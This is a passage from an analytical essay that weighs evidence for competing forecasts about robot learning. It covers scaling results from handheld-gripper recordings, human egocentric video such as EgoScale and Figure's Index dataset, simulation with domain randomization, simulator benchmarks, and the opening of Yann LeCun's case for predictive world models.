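Between the last two points, the failure rate fell from 47% to 25% while the data grew eightfold. That implies an exponent of about 0.30, close to Sartor and Thompson's average of 0.276. If the trend continued, 100,000 hours of data would bring the success rate to about 85%. Reaching 99% would take roughly 800 million hours, far more than anyone will record with handheld grippers. On this evidence, recordings can make a robot fairly competent in an unfamiliar room, but most of its reliability will have to come from other methods.

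Model size mattered less than data over the range Xiaomi tested. With the full 20,000 hours of data, the success rate was 61% for a 2-billion-parameter model, 75% for the 5-billion one and 79% for a 10-billion one.

Xiaomi also tested how quickly the finished model could learn four tasks that were absent from its robot data. It compared the model with π0.5, which Physical Intelligence had released in April 2025. Each model received an average of nine hours of demonstrations per task and then made ten attempts at each. Xiaomi (2026) also published results with four times as much data:

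| Task | Xiaomi, 9 hours | π0.5, 9 hours | Xiaomi, 36 hours | π0.5, 36 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing a phone | 70% | 30% | 80% | 40% |
| Refilling a printer | 70% | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Loading laundry | 80% | 40% | 100% | 50% |
| Packing a box | 80% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 75% | 40% | 85% | 53% |

The hours are averages across the four tasks. Ten attempts per task are too few to conclude much from any single row, and Xiaomi's printer score even fell when the model received more data. The overall lead of 30 successes to 16, out of 40 attempts each, is too large to explain by luck.

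π0.7, which Physical Intelligence had announced three months earlier, would have been a fairer baseline. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the gripper data, because the two models differ in design and in much of their other training.

### Tests that the companies didn't choose

Generalist and Xiaomi each chose the tasks, ran the trials and decided what counted as success. Generalist acknowledged that GEN-1 doesn't reach 99% on every task it has tried, so its headline average covers tasks on which the model did well. Both companies also stand to gain financially from good results. Generalist raised $400 million at a $2 billion valuation two months after announcing GEN-1 (Dotson, 2026, *Generalist AI raises $400M at $2B valuation to build general intelligence*).

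Benchmarks designed by other people are a partial check. On RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen jobs, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 averaged 57.4%, compared with 46.6% for the previous best and 16.9% for π0.5. On jobs that combined several steps in ways absent from training, its success rate was 32.1%, compared with 1.2% for π0.5. On RoboDojo, a much harder simulated benchmark, Xiaomi's model came first with a success rate of only 13.9%.

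Xiaomi's model therefore still beats π0.5 on RoboCasa365, whose tasks Xiaomi didn't choose, but its success rates no longer reach 75%. Some of the drop may come from the simulated images, which look different from the real footage in the pretraining data. The tests are also harder, with many more tasks and more steps in each.

Xiaomi's scaling experiment is the closest thing to an outside replication of GEN-0. Xiaomi used different grippers and found that more human recordings reduced prediction error and increased the number of completed jobs. The experiment didn't test Generalist's claim that GEN-1 reaches 99% after an hour of robot data, and the evidence for that claim still comes from Generalist. The Robot Report's *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (2026) attributes the figures to the company.

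Robots in paid work offer another kind of evidence, because customers need the job done whether or not it makes a good demonstration. In February 2026, Physical Intelligence published results for its π0.6 model from Weave, a partner company that uses it to fold laundry. Adding Weave's recordings to the model's pretraining halved the number of human interventions per load, even though the versions with and without the recordings both received task-specific training. As a partner, Weave has its own interest in favorable results.

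### What the companies predicted

The companies' forecasts for 2025 and 2026 are mostly about direction, and few have a date or a threshold.

| Date | Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Levine hopes that a robot will be competently doing a job people want done within "one or two" years | Largely correct, with some human help |
| September 2025 | Levine's median estimate for robots that can run a household on their own is five years | Due in 2030 |
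| April 2026 | Generalist expects its next generation of models to master more complex tasks | Unclear |
| April 2026 | Generalist expects the data needed per task to fall over time | Correct so far, on Generalist's own evidence |

On a generous reading, Levine's first forecast came true early. According to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026), Weave's robot was working at a laundry by February 2026 and ran on its own 92% of the time. Another Physical Intelligence partner had a robot packing 165 items an hour in a warehouse. A person still controlled the laundry robot for about five minutes of every hour, so whether it was doing the job "competently enough" is debatable. In October, Physical Intelligence began letting other companies train its models for their own robots, which should produce better evidence about how widely the models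 work.

Generalist reports that GEN-1.5 can learn a new task from as little as 12 seconds of demonstration, which supports its forecast about data needs. Its broader prediction is harder to judge, because a model that learns a task quickly may not complete it successfully 99 times out of 100.

Generalist's promise about data collection was easier to check. In November 2025 it was adding more than 10,000 hours a week. At that rate it would have had about 490,000 hours five months later, when it reported over half a million. The company also used its scaling law to predict GEN-0's error at handling clothes after training on a billion recorded movements. The result could support or undermine the theory, but the GEN-1 announcement doesn't include it.

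## Human video as a substitute for robot data

Handheld grippers let people collect data without a robot, but someone still has to build and distribute them. Some backers of the interaction-data forecast now want to do without the grippers too. They train robots on egocentric video, filmed from the viewpoint of a person doing the job with bare hands.

This kind of data is cheap and varied. *EgoDex* (Hoque, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls it "passively scalable" because people can record it while doing things they would have done anyway. The American robot company Figure argues in *Project Go-Big* that a humanoid sees and moves much as a person does, so it should be able to learn directly from everyday video. Figure filmed people moving around real homes, and its robot then learned to respond to commands such as "go to the fridge" without any robot demonstrations. But walking to a fridge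 is easier to learn from video than opening one, because the robot only has to choose a direction and a speed.

Human video has two weaknesses once the robot has to touch something. It shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press, so a loose grip on a jar lid can look just like a tight one. The human hand also has different proportions and joints from the robot's. To address the missing force information, *Ego2Contact* (2026) attempts to predict touch from the video itself, while *Ego2Real* (2026) uses demonstrations that record touch as well as images.

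### How a filmed hand becomes a robot movement

Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, describe the conversion in detail. The project was led by the chipmaker NVIDIA, and its method works like this:

1. A camera on the person's head records the job at 30 frames a second.
2. One program estimates how the camera moved through the room. Another locates 21 points on the hand, relative to the camera.
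3. Combining the two gives the wrist's position in the room. Without this step, a person who turned their head to the left would seem to have moved their hand to the right.
4. The software then expresses each wrist position relative to the start of a short stretch of movement, much as Xiaomi does with its grippers. In symbols, ΔW(t) = W(0)⁻¹ W(t), where W(t) is the position and orientation of the wrist at time t.
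5. For the fingers, the software looks for joint angles that reproduce the person's hand pose on a robot hand with 22 movable joints, without bending any joint past its limit.
6. The VLA learns to predict these wrist movements and finger angles, just as it would learn from gripper recordings.

By the end, the video gives the model almost the same input as a robot recording. The main thing missing is data on the robot's joint positions, which the researchers replace with a placeholder.

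The finger angles mattered. When Zheng and colleagues pretrained a model on wrist movements alone, the robot did badly on every task, often because it held tools too weakly or closed its hand too early. Using fingertip positions helped on some tasks, but small position errors could produce implausible joint angles.

The hand tracking is also imprecise, since most of the video comes from ordinary cameras in uncontrolled places. To compensate, the researchers added EgoDex, a dataset Apple recorded with its Vision Pro headset. It has only 829 hours of video, but the headset tracked every joint of each hand.

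### EgoScale

EgoScale's full collection has 20,854 hours of video. Less than a tenth of the footage comes from homes, and much of the rest comes from shops, repair businesses and food companies. EgoVerse, another recent egocentric dataset, has 1,362 hours, according to *Not All Actions Are Equal* (2026).

After pretraining the model on this video, the researchers also trained it on 344 tabletop tasks that both people and robots had performed in front of the same arrangement of cameras. They used about 50 hours of human recordings and 4 hours of robot recordings. Finally, they trained it on each test task with 100 teleoperated demonstrations, or 20 for the easiest.

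In tests that required a lot of dexterity, a robot with a fixed base had to roll up a T-shirt, separate one card from a deck, pick up fruit with tongs, unscrew a bottle cap and transfer liquid with a syringe. The full method improved the average success rate by 54% over a model with no pretraining. On most tasks, pretraining on human video helped more than the smaller set of matched recordings, and the two together worked best.

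To measure the effect of data, Zheng and colleagues pretrained models on between 1,000 and 20,000 hours of video and tested how well each predicted hand movements in new videos. The error fell by about the same amount with each doubling:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

L is the prediction error and D is the amount of video. The paper gives D in hours, but the error would then become negative at about 3,000 hours, so D is presumably in thousands of hours. If so, the error fell from 0.024 to 0.015. The formula can't hold forever, because it would reach zero error at roughly 3 million hours.

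The models' average completion score on the robot also improved, from 0.30 with 1,000 hours to 0.71 with 20,000. This score is more generous than a success rate, since picking up a single card without placing it earns 0.5. The shortfall from a perfect score fell from 0.70 to 0.29 with twenty times the data, which implies a scaling exponent of about 0.29. That is close to the 0.30 implied by Xiaomi's gripper experiments and the average of 0.276 in Sartor and Thompson's review.

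Multiplying the amount of human video seems to help about as much as multiplying other kinds of robot training data, but human video is easier to scale up. At an exponent of 0.29, reaching an average completion score of 0.95 would take around 8 million hours of video, which is too much to collect by teleoperation but perhaps not through a popular phone app.

EgoScale also produced some evidence of transfer to new tasks. After the second round of training, the model learned to fold a shirt from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, and succeeded 88% of the time. It succeeded 55% of the time at unscrewing water bottles, with one robot demonstration per bottle. Neither task had appeared in the second round, but that round included folding towels, so the robot was adapting a related skill when it folded the shirt. Models that skipped either of the first two rounds failed.

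The pretraining also helped a different robot, the Unitree G1, whose hands each have three fingers and seven joints. It raised the G1's success rate by more than 30 percentage points on both tasks tested, though the G1 first needed some recordings from its own body.

These results are encouraging, but they come from small tests, typically 20 attempts per task for each version of the model. They also give little information about how fast the robot works. The project web page for NVIDIA's *EgoScale* (2026) shows the robot at eight times its real speed.

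Video can also teach a robot about particular objects. NVIDIA reports that GR00T N1.5, one of its models for humanoids, succeeded 15% of the time with objects absent from its training, and 55% of the time after further training on human videos that included those objects. The second result is useful, but it isn't zero-shot with respect to the objects, because the model had seen them on video.

Companies that collect human video may still need robot data for their models to learn from it. Physical Intelligence pretrained models on increasingly varied robot data, then trained them all further on the same human videos. A model with no pretraining represented human and robot recordings quite separately. With more varied pretraining, the two representations overlapped, and the models did better on the tests of generalisation.

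### The Index dataset

Figure is collecting human video on a much larger scale than NVIDIA did. It pays people to film themselves at work through an app, and calls the resulting dataset Index. Figure's *Introducing Index* reports over 264,000 downloads, 44,000 weekly users and 16 million uploaded videos. Figure had paid contributors $15 million, a little under a dollar per video.

Figure says the app processes 30 minutes of video every second, which comes to about 43,000 hours a day. Generalist was adding just over 10,000 hours a week in November 2025. At Figure's rate, people would upload the 8 million hours in the EgoScale extrapolation in about six months. The 800 million hours that Xiaomi's results implied for a 99% success rate would take about 50 years.

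The usable amount is smaller because Figure filters out poor recordings, looks for fraud and discards videos that are too similar to ones it already has. It then balances the mix of tasks and adds written descriptions.

Figure calls Index the most diverse robot training dataset ever built, but its own numbers don't clearly support that:

| Per 1,000 hours of video | Index | EgoScale |
|---|---|---|
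| Different tasks | 373 | About 290 |
| Different objects | 1,146 | About 2,070 |
| Different places | 116 | About 470 |

The two teams may count these things differently, and Index could still contain more variety in total because it is so much larger.

### Helix 2.5 in thirty homes

Figure published its main evidence for Index on 17 September 2026. It had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in humanoids running a new model, Helix 2.5, to do three chores. Adcock (2026), Figure's founder, announced the results on X and posted four hours of video.

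Helix 2.5's results are zero-shot for places and objects, but not for tasks. The homes, toys, towels and bedding were new to the robots, but Figure had trained the model on each chore using data from other places, with a separate version of the model for each chore. The previous model, Helix 02, had already tidied a room in Figure's *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy* and made a bed in Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*.

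Park (2026) reports in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* that the robot got no partial credit. Depending on the task, it had to put all 13 to 15 toys in a basket, fold four towels and put them in a basket, or spread out a duvet with its top corners and two pillows in the right place. An attempt also failed if a person had to step in for safety, and the robot had a time limit of one minute per toy and three per towel. Ifanr's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) adds that the evaluation was blind, which should have made generous marking less likely.

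Figure ran the same tests on a second model with the same design and the same training on the chores, but no pretraining on Index:

| Chore | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making the bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Many reports give 9% as the overall success rate without Index, because the text of Figure's write-up uses that number. As Park points out, the write-up's chart shows 35 successes in 420 attempts, or 8.3%. The difference doesn't affect the conclusion.

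This is a good ablation, and a much larger test than most in robotics. The difference of 202 successes is too large to be due to chance. The result is also evidence that human video helps beyond tabletop tasks, since the robots had to walk around furniture, reposition themselves and use both arms.

The low scores partly reflect the length of the chores. If each toy is an independent chance to fail, a 40% success rate with about 14 toys means the robot handled each one correctly about 94% of the time. The same calculation gives about 89% for each towel.

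In the demonstration video, Figure's robot took over five minutes to fold four towels and about a minute and a half to tidy a room, according to Zhidx's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

### Starting from random weights

Like most VLAs, the first version of Helix started as a multimodal model, according to Figure's *Helix*. Helix 2.5 instead started with random weights, which held no knowledge, and its pretraining used only Index.

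This result seems to count against the multimodal-scaling forecast, because a robot can apparently learn to make a stranger's bed without first learning from billions of web pages. But Figure didn't publish a version of Helix 2.5 that started from a multimodal model before training on Index, so it's unclear whether web knowledge would have raised the score further. EgoScale did start from a multimodal model.

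The baseline is also weak, because the model without Index was trained only on data for its chores, and few companies would build a robot that way. The rise from 8% to 56% is an improvement over no pretraining, so it doesn't measure how much Index improves on the usual starting point.

Figure's comparison with Helix 02 is closer to that second question, because Helix 02 did start from a multimodal model. Tencent Tech's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that Helix 2.5 reached a similar success rate with half as much training data for the chore. Helix 02 also had the advantage of working where Figure had collected its data. Since the two models differ in other ways, Index may not account for all of the improvement.

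Figure says that none of the three chores makes up more than 1.9% of Index. That share could still be a lot of training data, since 1.9% of a million hours of video would be 19,000 hours of making beds. The low percentage therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model learned general skills and not just the tested chores.

### Is this generalisation?

Adcock called generalisation the "holy grail" of robotics and defined it as "doing work in unseen places". Two competitors objected within days, according to GeekPark's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026).

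Tony Zhao, who runs the home-robot company Sunday Robotics, pointed out that the robots failed almost half the time. He argued that useful work requires reliability as well as generalisation. Nikolai Ensslen, a co-founder of the motion-control company Synapticon who is now developing humanoids, praised Figure for publishing its success rates but said they prove that robots trained by imitation don't generalise. He thinks a system generalises only if it works in a new place every time.

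I think Zhao is right and Ensslen is mostly wrong. Ensslen's definition combines how often a robot succeeds with how much worse it does somewhere new, and these are better kept separate. A robot that succeeded 56% of the time in both its own laboratory and a stranger's home would be unreliable, but it would have generalised well. Helix 02's similar success rate in a familiar place suggests that something like this happened. A better test would be to run Helix 2.5 itself in homes where Figure had collected training data.

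There are also limits to how unfamiliar the homes were. All 30 were in one region, and GeekPark's reporter thought they still looked a lot like well-lit show homes.

Sunday's robot folded 778 of 785 garments (99.1%). GeekPark warns against comparing this directly with Figure's result, because Figure's robot had to fold four towels in a row and put them all in a basket. At 99.1% per item, a robot would fold four in a row about 96% of the time, so the difference in scoring explains only a little of the gap. The rest could come from differences in the robots, the fabrics or how familiar the rooms were.

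When Zhao asked earlier why Helix 02 handled only plastic tableware, Adcock posted a video of it handling glass. The nearest thing to an answer about the thirty homes is in Figure's original write-up. According to Tencent Tech, Figure says there that it hasn't solved general-purpose humanoid robotics. The company presents the result as first evidence that robots can learn whole-body skills from people and use them in new places.

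Figure expects more data to fix the failures. It pretrained four models, each on twice as much of Index as the last, and the error in predicting the robot's next action fell each time. Figure predicted the fourth model's error almost exactly from the results of the first three. But as with GEN-0, we can't tell from a lower prediction error how many more chores the robot would finish.

Figure says it is "on a path to 100x" with Index. If failures fell with the same exponent as in NVIDIA's EgoScale tests, a rough guess is that a hundred times as much video would raise the robot's success rate on chores from 56% to about 88%.

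## The forecast that simulation and synthetic 3D data will close the gaps

Even if Figure collects a hundred times as much video, people will have to film it. Backers of the simulation forecast would rather have robots practise in virtual worlds, where developers can generate as much experience as they will pay for. A simulated robot can drop a glass a million times without breaking a real one, and thousands of copies can practise at once.

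Simulation also avoids both weaknesses of human video. The robot practises with its own body instead of a person's, and the simulator records how hard each finger presses. It also records exactly where every object is and whether the job succeeded. If skills learned this way work on physical robots (sim-to-real transfer), computing power could replace most real-world recording.

NVIDIA is the most prominent backer of this forecast. It publishes free software for building simulations and sells the chips that run them. Jensen Huang, its chief executive at the time, said AI for the physical world rests on simulation, synthetic data and computers close to the machine (van der Hoeven, 2026, *NVIDIA at CES 2026*). Skild AI, an American company that wants one model to control many kinds of robot, also relies heavily on training in simulation. World Labs and Google DeepMind's Genie team build models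 that generate virtual worlds, which could save engineers from designing every training environment by hand.

### Jensen Huang's prediction for 2026

Huang made the boldest dated prediction. When asked at the CES trade show in January 2026 how long humanoid robots would take to match human-level ability, he replied "This year," according to TechSpot (2026).

Taken literally, the forecast has failed. In Figure's September test, humanoids completed only 56% of their attempts at three household chores.

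Huang may have meant something narrower, because he also said that robots' hands weren't ready. He called fine motor skills "extremely hard", since hands and motors are difficult to build and robots need touch as well as sight. He expected walking to improve first, then large movements and grasping, and fine dexterity last. He gave no dates for these stages, so nobody can check the narrower forecast.

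His other forecast is even vaguer. In January 2025 he said that a "ChatGPT moment" for robotics was "around the corner". A year later he called it "nearly here" in a speech, while a press release that week quoted him as saying it was "here", as Fortune (2026) pointed out.

### How Helix 02 learned to walk

Simulation has already worked well for walking. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a controller that learned entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 parallel environments. If each ran at normal speed, one hour of training would provide about 23 years of practice. The controller is a small network with 10 million parameters that replaced 109,504 lines of handwritten code and sends commands to the robot's joints 1,000 times a second.

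The main risk in this kind of training is that the network learns the quirks of one simulator. If the virtual floor has slightly more grip than a real one, the robot may learn a stride that makes it slip. Engineers reduce this risk with domain randomization, which varies the simulated physics:

1. Engineers build a virtual copy of the robot.
2. They duplicate it many times and give each duplicate slightly different physics. Figure doesn't list what it varied, but engineers typically change the robot's weight, its motor strength, the floor's friction and the delay between a command and the movement.
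3. Each duplicate tries to reproduce recorded human movements. Figure used over 1,000 hours of them, converted to fit the robot's joints.
4. The software scores every attempt and adjusts a single shared network towards the commands that scored well.
5. The network receives the state of the joints and the motion of the body, but nobody tells it the friction or the weight. It therefore has to find movements that work across the whole range, or adapt to how the body responds.
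6. Engineers load the finished network onto a physical robot. If the real physics lies within the range they simulated, the robot is effectively one more duplicate.

In symbols, training looks for the network settings θ that maximise

J(θ) = the average of R(θ, ξ) over all ξ

where ξ is one set of physical properties and R is the score that the network earns with them.

Recordings of people still supplied the movements to copy. Figure describes simulated training only for this lowest layer of Helix 02. A separate network uses cameras and touch sensors to decide where the hands and the rest of the body should go.

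### Why hands are harder than legs

Domain randomization suits walking because engineers know the robot's body well and most indoor floors are hard and flat. A robot can also often correct a small slip with its next step. Figure's controller works without camera images, so its simulation doesn't need to look realistic.

Hands have to deal with objects whose weight, shape and surface nobody has measured. Friction is a good example. Two fingers can lift an object only if

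2μF ≥ mg

where F is the force from each finger, μ is the friction coefficient and mg is the object's weight. A half-kilogram bottle weighs 4.9 newtons. With μ at 0.5, each finger must press with at least 4.9 newtons. If the bottle is wet and μ falls to 0.25, the minimum doubles to 9.8. A robot that practised with both could learn to squeeze hard every time, which would be fine for the bottle but would ruin a strawberry. To choose the right grip, it has to notice when something starts to slip, so the simulator has to get touch right too.

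Errors in shape cause similar problems. In *ZeroBot* (2026), some grasps worked in simulation but made the robot collide with the real object, because the virtual object was incomplete. Cloth is even harder, since it can bend almost anywhere and fold against itself.

Simulators are improving at this. Docca (2026), in *Practice Makes Precise*, writes that NVIDIA's robot-training software can now model cables and cloth. The company MicroAGI is using it to train a robot to swap Ethernet cables, though Docca gives no success rate. *Function-Preserving Data Generation for Zero-Shot Real-to-Sim-to-Real Manipulation* (2026) describes robots that learned from 3,000 synthetic episodes to do jobs such as fastening screws and removing a gear, then did them in the real world without further training.

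The strongest results still involve rigid objects. *MolmoB0T* (2026) reports a 79.2% success rate for a model trained only in simulation and tested on a real robot handling objects from a fixed position, more than double the rate of a version of π0.5. Its simulator covers rigid objects and objects with moving parts, such as drawers, but not soft objects. *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) reports a success rate of only 35% for a robot arm trained on about 800 synthetic demonstrations per task. The tasks differ, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

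### A controlled test on a humanoid

*Zero-HLM* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and real demonstrations on the same robot, a Unitree G1. The robot had to put a banana in a basket, pick up a hat and place it on a cabinet, and kick a cabinet door shut and then carry a fruit basket to a stool.

The researchers photographed the room with a phone, and an AI agent built a virtual copy with realistic weights and hinges. The copy took about seven hours and cost $23. A person then steered the simulated robot through each task 15 times. Software created new demonstrations by moving the objects and shifting the hand's path to match:

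new hand pose = T_new × T_old⁻¹ × old hand pose

T_old and T_new are the object's original and new poses. If the banana moves ten centimetres to the left, so does the hand.

The simulator ran each new demonstration and kept only the successes. When the robot stopped slightly off target, the software moved the furniture to compensate and tried again, which would be hard to do in a real room. In a test on the banana task, the share of usable demonstrations fell from 61% to 16% without this adjustment.

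Yang and colleagues trained the same model, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, on different sets of demonstrations and tested each version on the physical robot:

| Demonstrations per task | Banana | Hat | Fruit basket | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 real | 8 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 46.7% |
| 100 simulated | 7 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 43.3% |
| 800 simulated | 12 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 66.7% |
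| 100 real and 800 simulated | 11 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 53.3% |

A simulated demonstration helped about as much as a real one, and the computer could make more of them. The version trained on 800 simulated demonstrations probably didn't beat the one trained on 100 real ones by luck, although 60 attempts per version is a small sample. Because the model was already pretrained, the experiment shows only that simulation can replace task-specific recordings.

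The advantage was larger when the researchers moved the objects or the robot's starting point. The version trained on real demonstrations succeeded in 23 of 100 attempts, and the version trained on simulated data succeeded in 69. Only the simulated training had included those layouts, so the result shows how easily simulation can cover more layouts, but it isn't evidence of generalisation to unfamiliar ones.

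Simulated images transferred less well than simulated movements. In a small test with five attempts per condition, Yang and colleagues mixed real and simulated demonstrations of picking up the banana from two parts of the table. The robot succeeded twice in one part and four times in the other. When they replaced the simulated images with real ones and kept the same movements, it succeeded every time. This difference may also explain why adding real demonstrations to the 800 simulated ones made the results worse.

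Eight times as much simulated data cut the failure rate from 56.7% to 33.3%, which implies a scaling exponent of about 0.26, close to the average in Sartor and Thompson's review. If the trend held, a 99% success rate would take roughly 740 million simulated demonstrations per task. At the speed Yang and colleagues achieved, a thousand machines like theirs, with eight graphics chips each, would need about 16 months. That is a lot of computing for one task, but more practical than collecting the 800 million hours of human recordings that Xiaomi's results implied.

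This estimate rests on two points and makes the doubtful assumption that enough simulated data could remove every failure. More computing power can produce more data, but it can't correct errors in how a simulator models friction or appearance, so the forecast also depends on better simulators.

### Generated data and GR00T 2

NVIDIA acknowledges that simulation often suffers from a sim-to-real gap and needs "heavy manual engineering". Its DreamGen system instead uses a generative world model to produce synthetic robot training data. NVIDIA reports that such data helped GR00T N1.5 make some progress on 12 new kinds of action, while its predecessor mostly repeated tasks it had been trained on.

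GR00T 2, which NVIDIA announced in November 2026, relies much more on recordings. *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026) lists about 403,000 hours of human video, 23,500 hours of teleoperation and 10,000 hours of handheld-gripper recordings in the model's pretraining data. Human video makes up 92% of that total, and the list includes no simulated practice. With more human video, the model's average progress on 72 real tasks rose from 50% to 70%. GR00T 2 is therefore better evidence for the interaction-data forecast than for the simulation forecast, even though it is the flagship robot model of NVIDIA, simulation's leading backer. Docca presents simulation mainly as a way to refine and test a model after pretraining.

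NVIDIA also tested GR00T 2 on 50 tasks that were new to the robot. The model succeeded 40% of the time with no demonstrations of the task, 71% with one and 95% with five. Docca's announcement says that it completed 40 of the 50 tasks "at least once" without demonstrations. That share is higher than the 40% success rate because a task counted as completed after a single success.

In a press release on 1 December, NVIDIA described GR00T 2 as an open model that learns dexterous skills from human demonstrations and transfers them between robot bodies. The press release contained no new test results for the model. According to 易, NVIDIA planned to release the model's weights and code that month.

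### Synthetic questions about space

The case for simulation is stronger for the spatial gap, because questions about layout depend on geometry, not friction or force. Zhang and colleagues relied on this to build GST-Train, the training set for the small model that beat every general model they tested on GST-Bench. Their software moves a camera through virtual homes, writes questions from templates, and calculates the answers from the known positions of the camera and the objects.

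The training helped much more with some skills than with others:

| Task | Before | After | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to an object outside the current view | 5.57 | 39.70 | 41.50 |
| Direction to that object | 18.75 | 53.72 | 75.00 |
| Which way the camera faces on a map | 17.64 | 44.39 | 85.00 |
| Which of four paths on a map the camera took | 25.12 | 51.66 | 90.00 |
| Which bare floor plan matches the home | 25.28 | 37.08 | 85.00 |

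The model judged distance nearly as well as people, who do it badly, but it remained far behind them at relating the video to a map. The test homes were absent from training, so the model hadn't memorised them. But the same software made the training and test questions, and both used simulated homes. Part of the improvement may therefore come from familiarity with the format, and the improvement could shrink on video of real homes.

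### Simulators as a test bed

Even if robots learn mostly from recordings, simulators can still test them. A physical trial needs a robot and someone to put everything back, while a simulator can reset itself thousands of times. *MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026) offers more than 230,000 virtual indoor environments and eight basic tasks, such as picking up an object or opening a door.

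Current models haven't mastered these tests:

| Benchmark | A specialised robot model | A general multimodal model |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa365 (kitchen jobs) | GR00T 2, 67.2% | Not reported |
| RoboDojo | Xiaomi-Robotics-1, 13.9% | Claude Fable 5.2, 64.9% (two-arm tasks) |
| RoboLab-120 | Praxis-1, 46.2% | GPT-6 Astra, 74.8% |
| MolmoSpaces | Ash-Droid, 30.8% | Not reported |

GR00T 2 beat the July RoboCasa365 record of *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* by about ten points only four months later. The Praxis-1 score comes from Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026), and the MolmoSpaces score comes from a news digest, AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*, which lists 20.5% for the original π0.5.

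易 reports surprisingly high scores for the general models, but GPT-6 Astra took 18.56 seconds to compute each response. A simulator can pause during that time, while real objects, such as a falling cup, keep moving. Claude's RoboDojo score covers only two-arm tasks, so it isn't directly comparable with Xiaomi's.

Rob (2026), in *GR00T 2, открытые веса и главная проблема роботов*, reports that one undocumented setting in a test procedure can change a robot model's success rate by up to 55 percentage points. Rob is an AI agent that writes for the website Eclibra, so the figure needs confirmation. Rob also notes that NVIDIA itself measured GR00T 2's RoboCasa365 score, and that the model got 35.5% on another leaderboard.

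Several teams have compared simulated scores with results from physical robots:

| Study | Comparison | Agreement | Simulated scores against real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026) | 22 pairings of robot and task | Correlation 0.97 | From 11 points lower to 8 higher |
| Kim and colleagues | Robot models picking up objects | Correlation 0.96 | Not reported |
| *WorldComposer* (2026) | Four robot models on three tasks | Correlation 0.91 | Close |
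| *SO-101 Bench* (2026) | Five robot models | Identical ranking | Higher for all five |
| *DREAM* (2026) | Three model designs on two tasks | Ranking preserved | Mostly 7 to 14 points lower |

Generated video can also be used to test robot models. *RoboWorld* (2026) evaluated eight of them in a world model instead of the physical world, and the results had a correlation of 0.989 with a real-world leaderboard.

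Even with these strong correlations, a robot that scores 67% on RoboCasa365 may not succeed 67% of the time in a real kitchen. Two simulators can both rank models correctly while one is too easy and the other too hard, as the last two rows show. A correlation can also be high simply because some tasks are much harder than others, both in simulation and in reality.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends also measuring how large the ranking mistakes are. For each robot model, researchers look at the other models that the simulator placed on the wrong side of it and find the largest gap in real performance. They then average those gaps across all the models. In Yang and colleagues' banana test, the simulator preferred the model trained on 100 simulated demonstrations, but on the real robot that model succeeded 35% of the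 time, compared with 40% for the one trained on 100 real demonstrations. The average gap is only 5 percentage points, or one attempt out of 20.

Simulators are therefore already useful for choosing between robot models that differ widely. There is less evidence that they are useful for tasks on which sim-to-real training also works poorly. For example, the correlation that Kim and colleagues report is for picking up objects, and it may not hold for folding a towel.

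## The forecast that new predictive architectures are needed

Backers of the predictive-architecture forecast want robots to learn from video what actions lead to, and to predict the result of a movement before making it. A simulator, by contrast, calculates the result from physical rules that engineers have written. Yann LeCun, the best-known backer, won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks and left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence). According to Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026), an unofficial summary of his Davos talk, he compares today's vision-language-action models (VLAs) to the expert systems of the 1980s, which worked on narrow problems but cost too much to extend.

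### LeCun's argument

The argument starts from a difference between words and images. A language model chooses the next word from a fixed list and can give each candidate a probability. No such list exists for the next camera image, because the physical world is continuous and partly unpredictable. In an interview with Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, LeCun gave the example of a pen balanced on a hand. Anyone can predict that the pen will fall, but not in which direction.

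A model trained to predict pixels still has to fill in the whole image. If the pen falls left half the time and right half the time, the image with the smallest average error shows a faint pen on both sides. Newer video generators avoid this blur by producing a sharp video of one outcome, but LeCun thinks these videos look right and get the physics wrong. In his view, both kinds of model waste capacity on details that don't matter, such as the texture of the wall behind the pen. He told Gamble that he spent about ten years trying to make pixel prediction work and failed.

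LeCun then argues that planning requires a model that predicts the consequences of actions. A VLA goes straight from a camera image to a movement, so it can't compare what two movements would do. A world model can make that comparison, and it could in principle plan a task nobody has demonstrated. LeCun's usual example is a ten-year-old who can clear a dinner table and fill the dishwasher on the first attempt.

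He also argues that text doesn't contain enough information. In *World Models* (2026), slides for a lecture at Brown University, he estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has received about 110 trillion bytes through the eyes. A large language model trains on about 90 trillion bytes of text. The comparison is rough, because each moment of vision looks much like the last and so adds little new information per byte. The argument also applies only to models trained on text alone, and the robot companies in this debate already train on video or recorded movement.

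LeCun wants world models that can plan at several levels of detail, but this important part of his approach is still missing. A person planning a trip from New York to Paris, for example, thinks first about catching a plane, then about getting a taxi, and never about individual muscles. At Davos, LeCun called the problem of building models that plan this way "completely unsolved".

### What LeCun and AMI Labs have predicted

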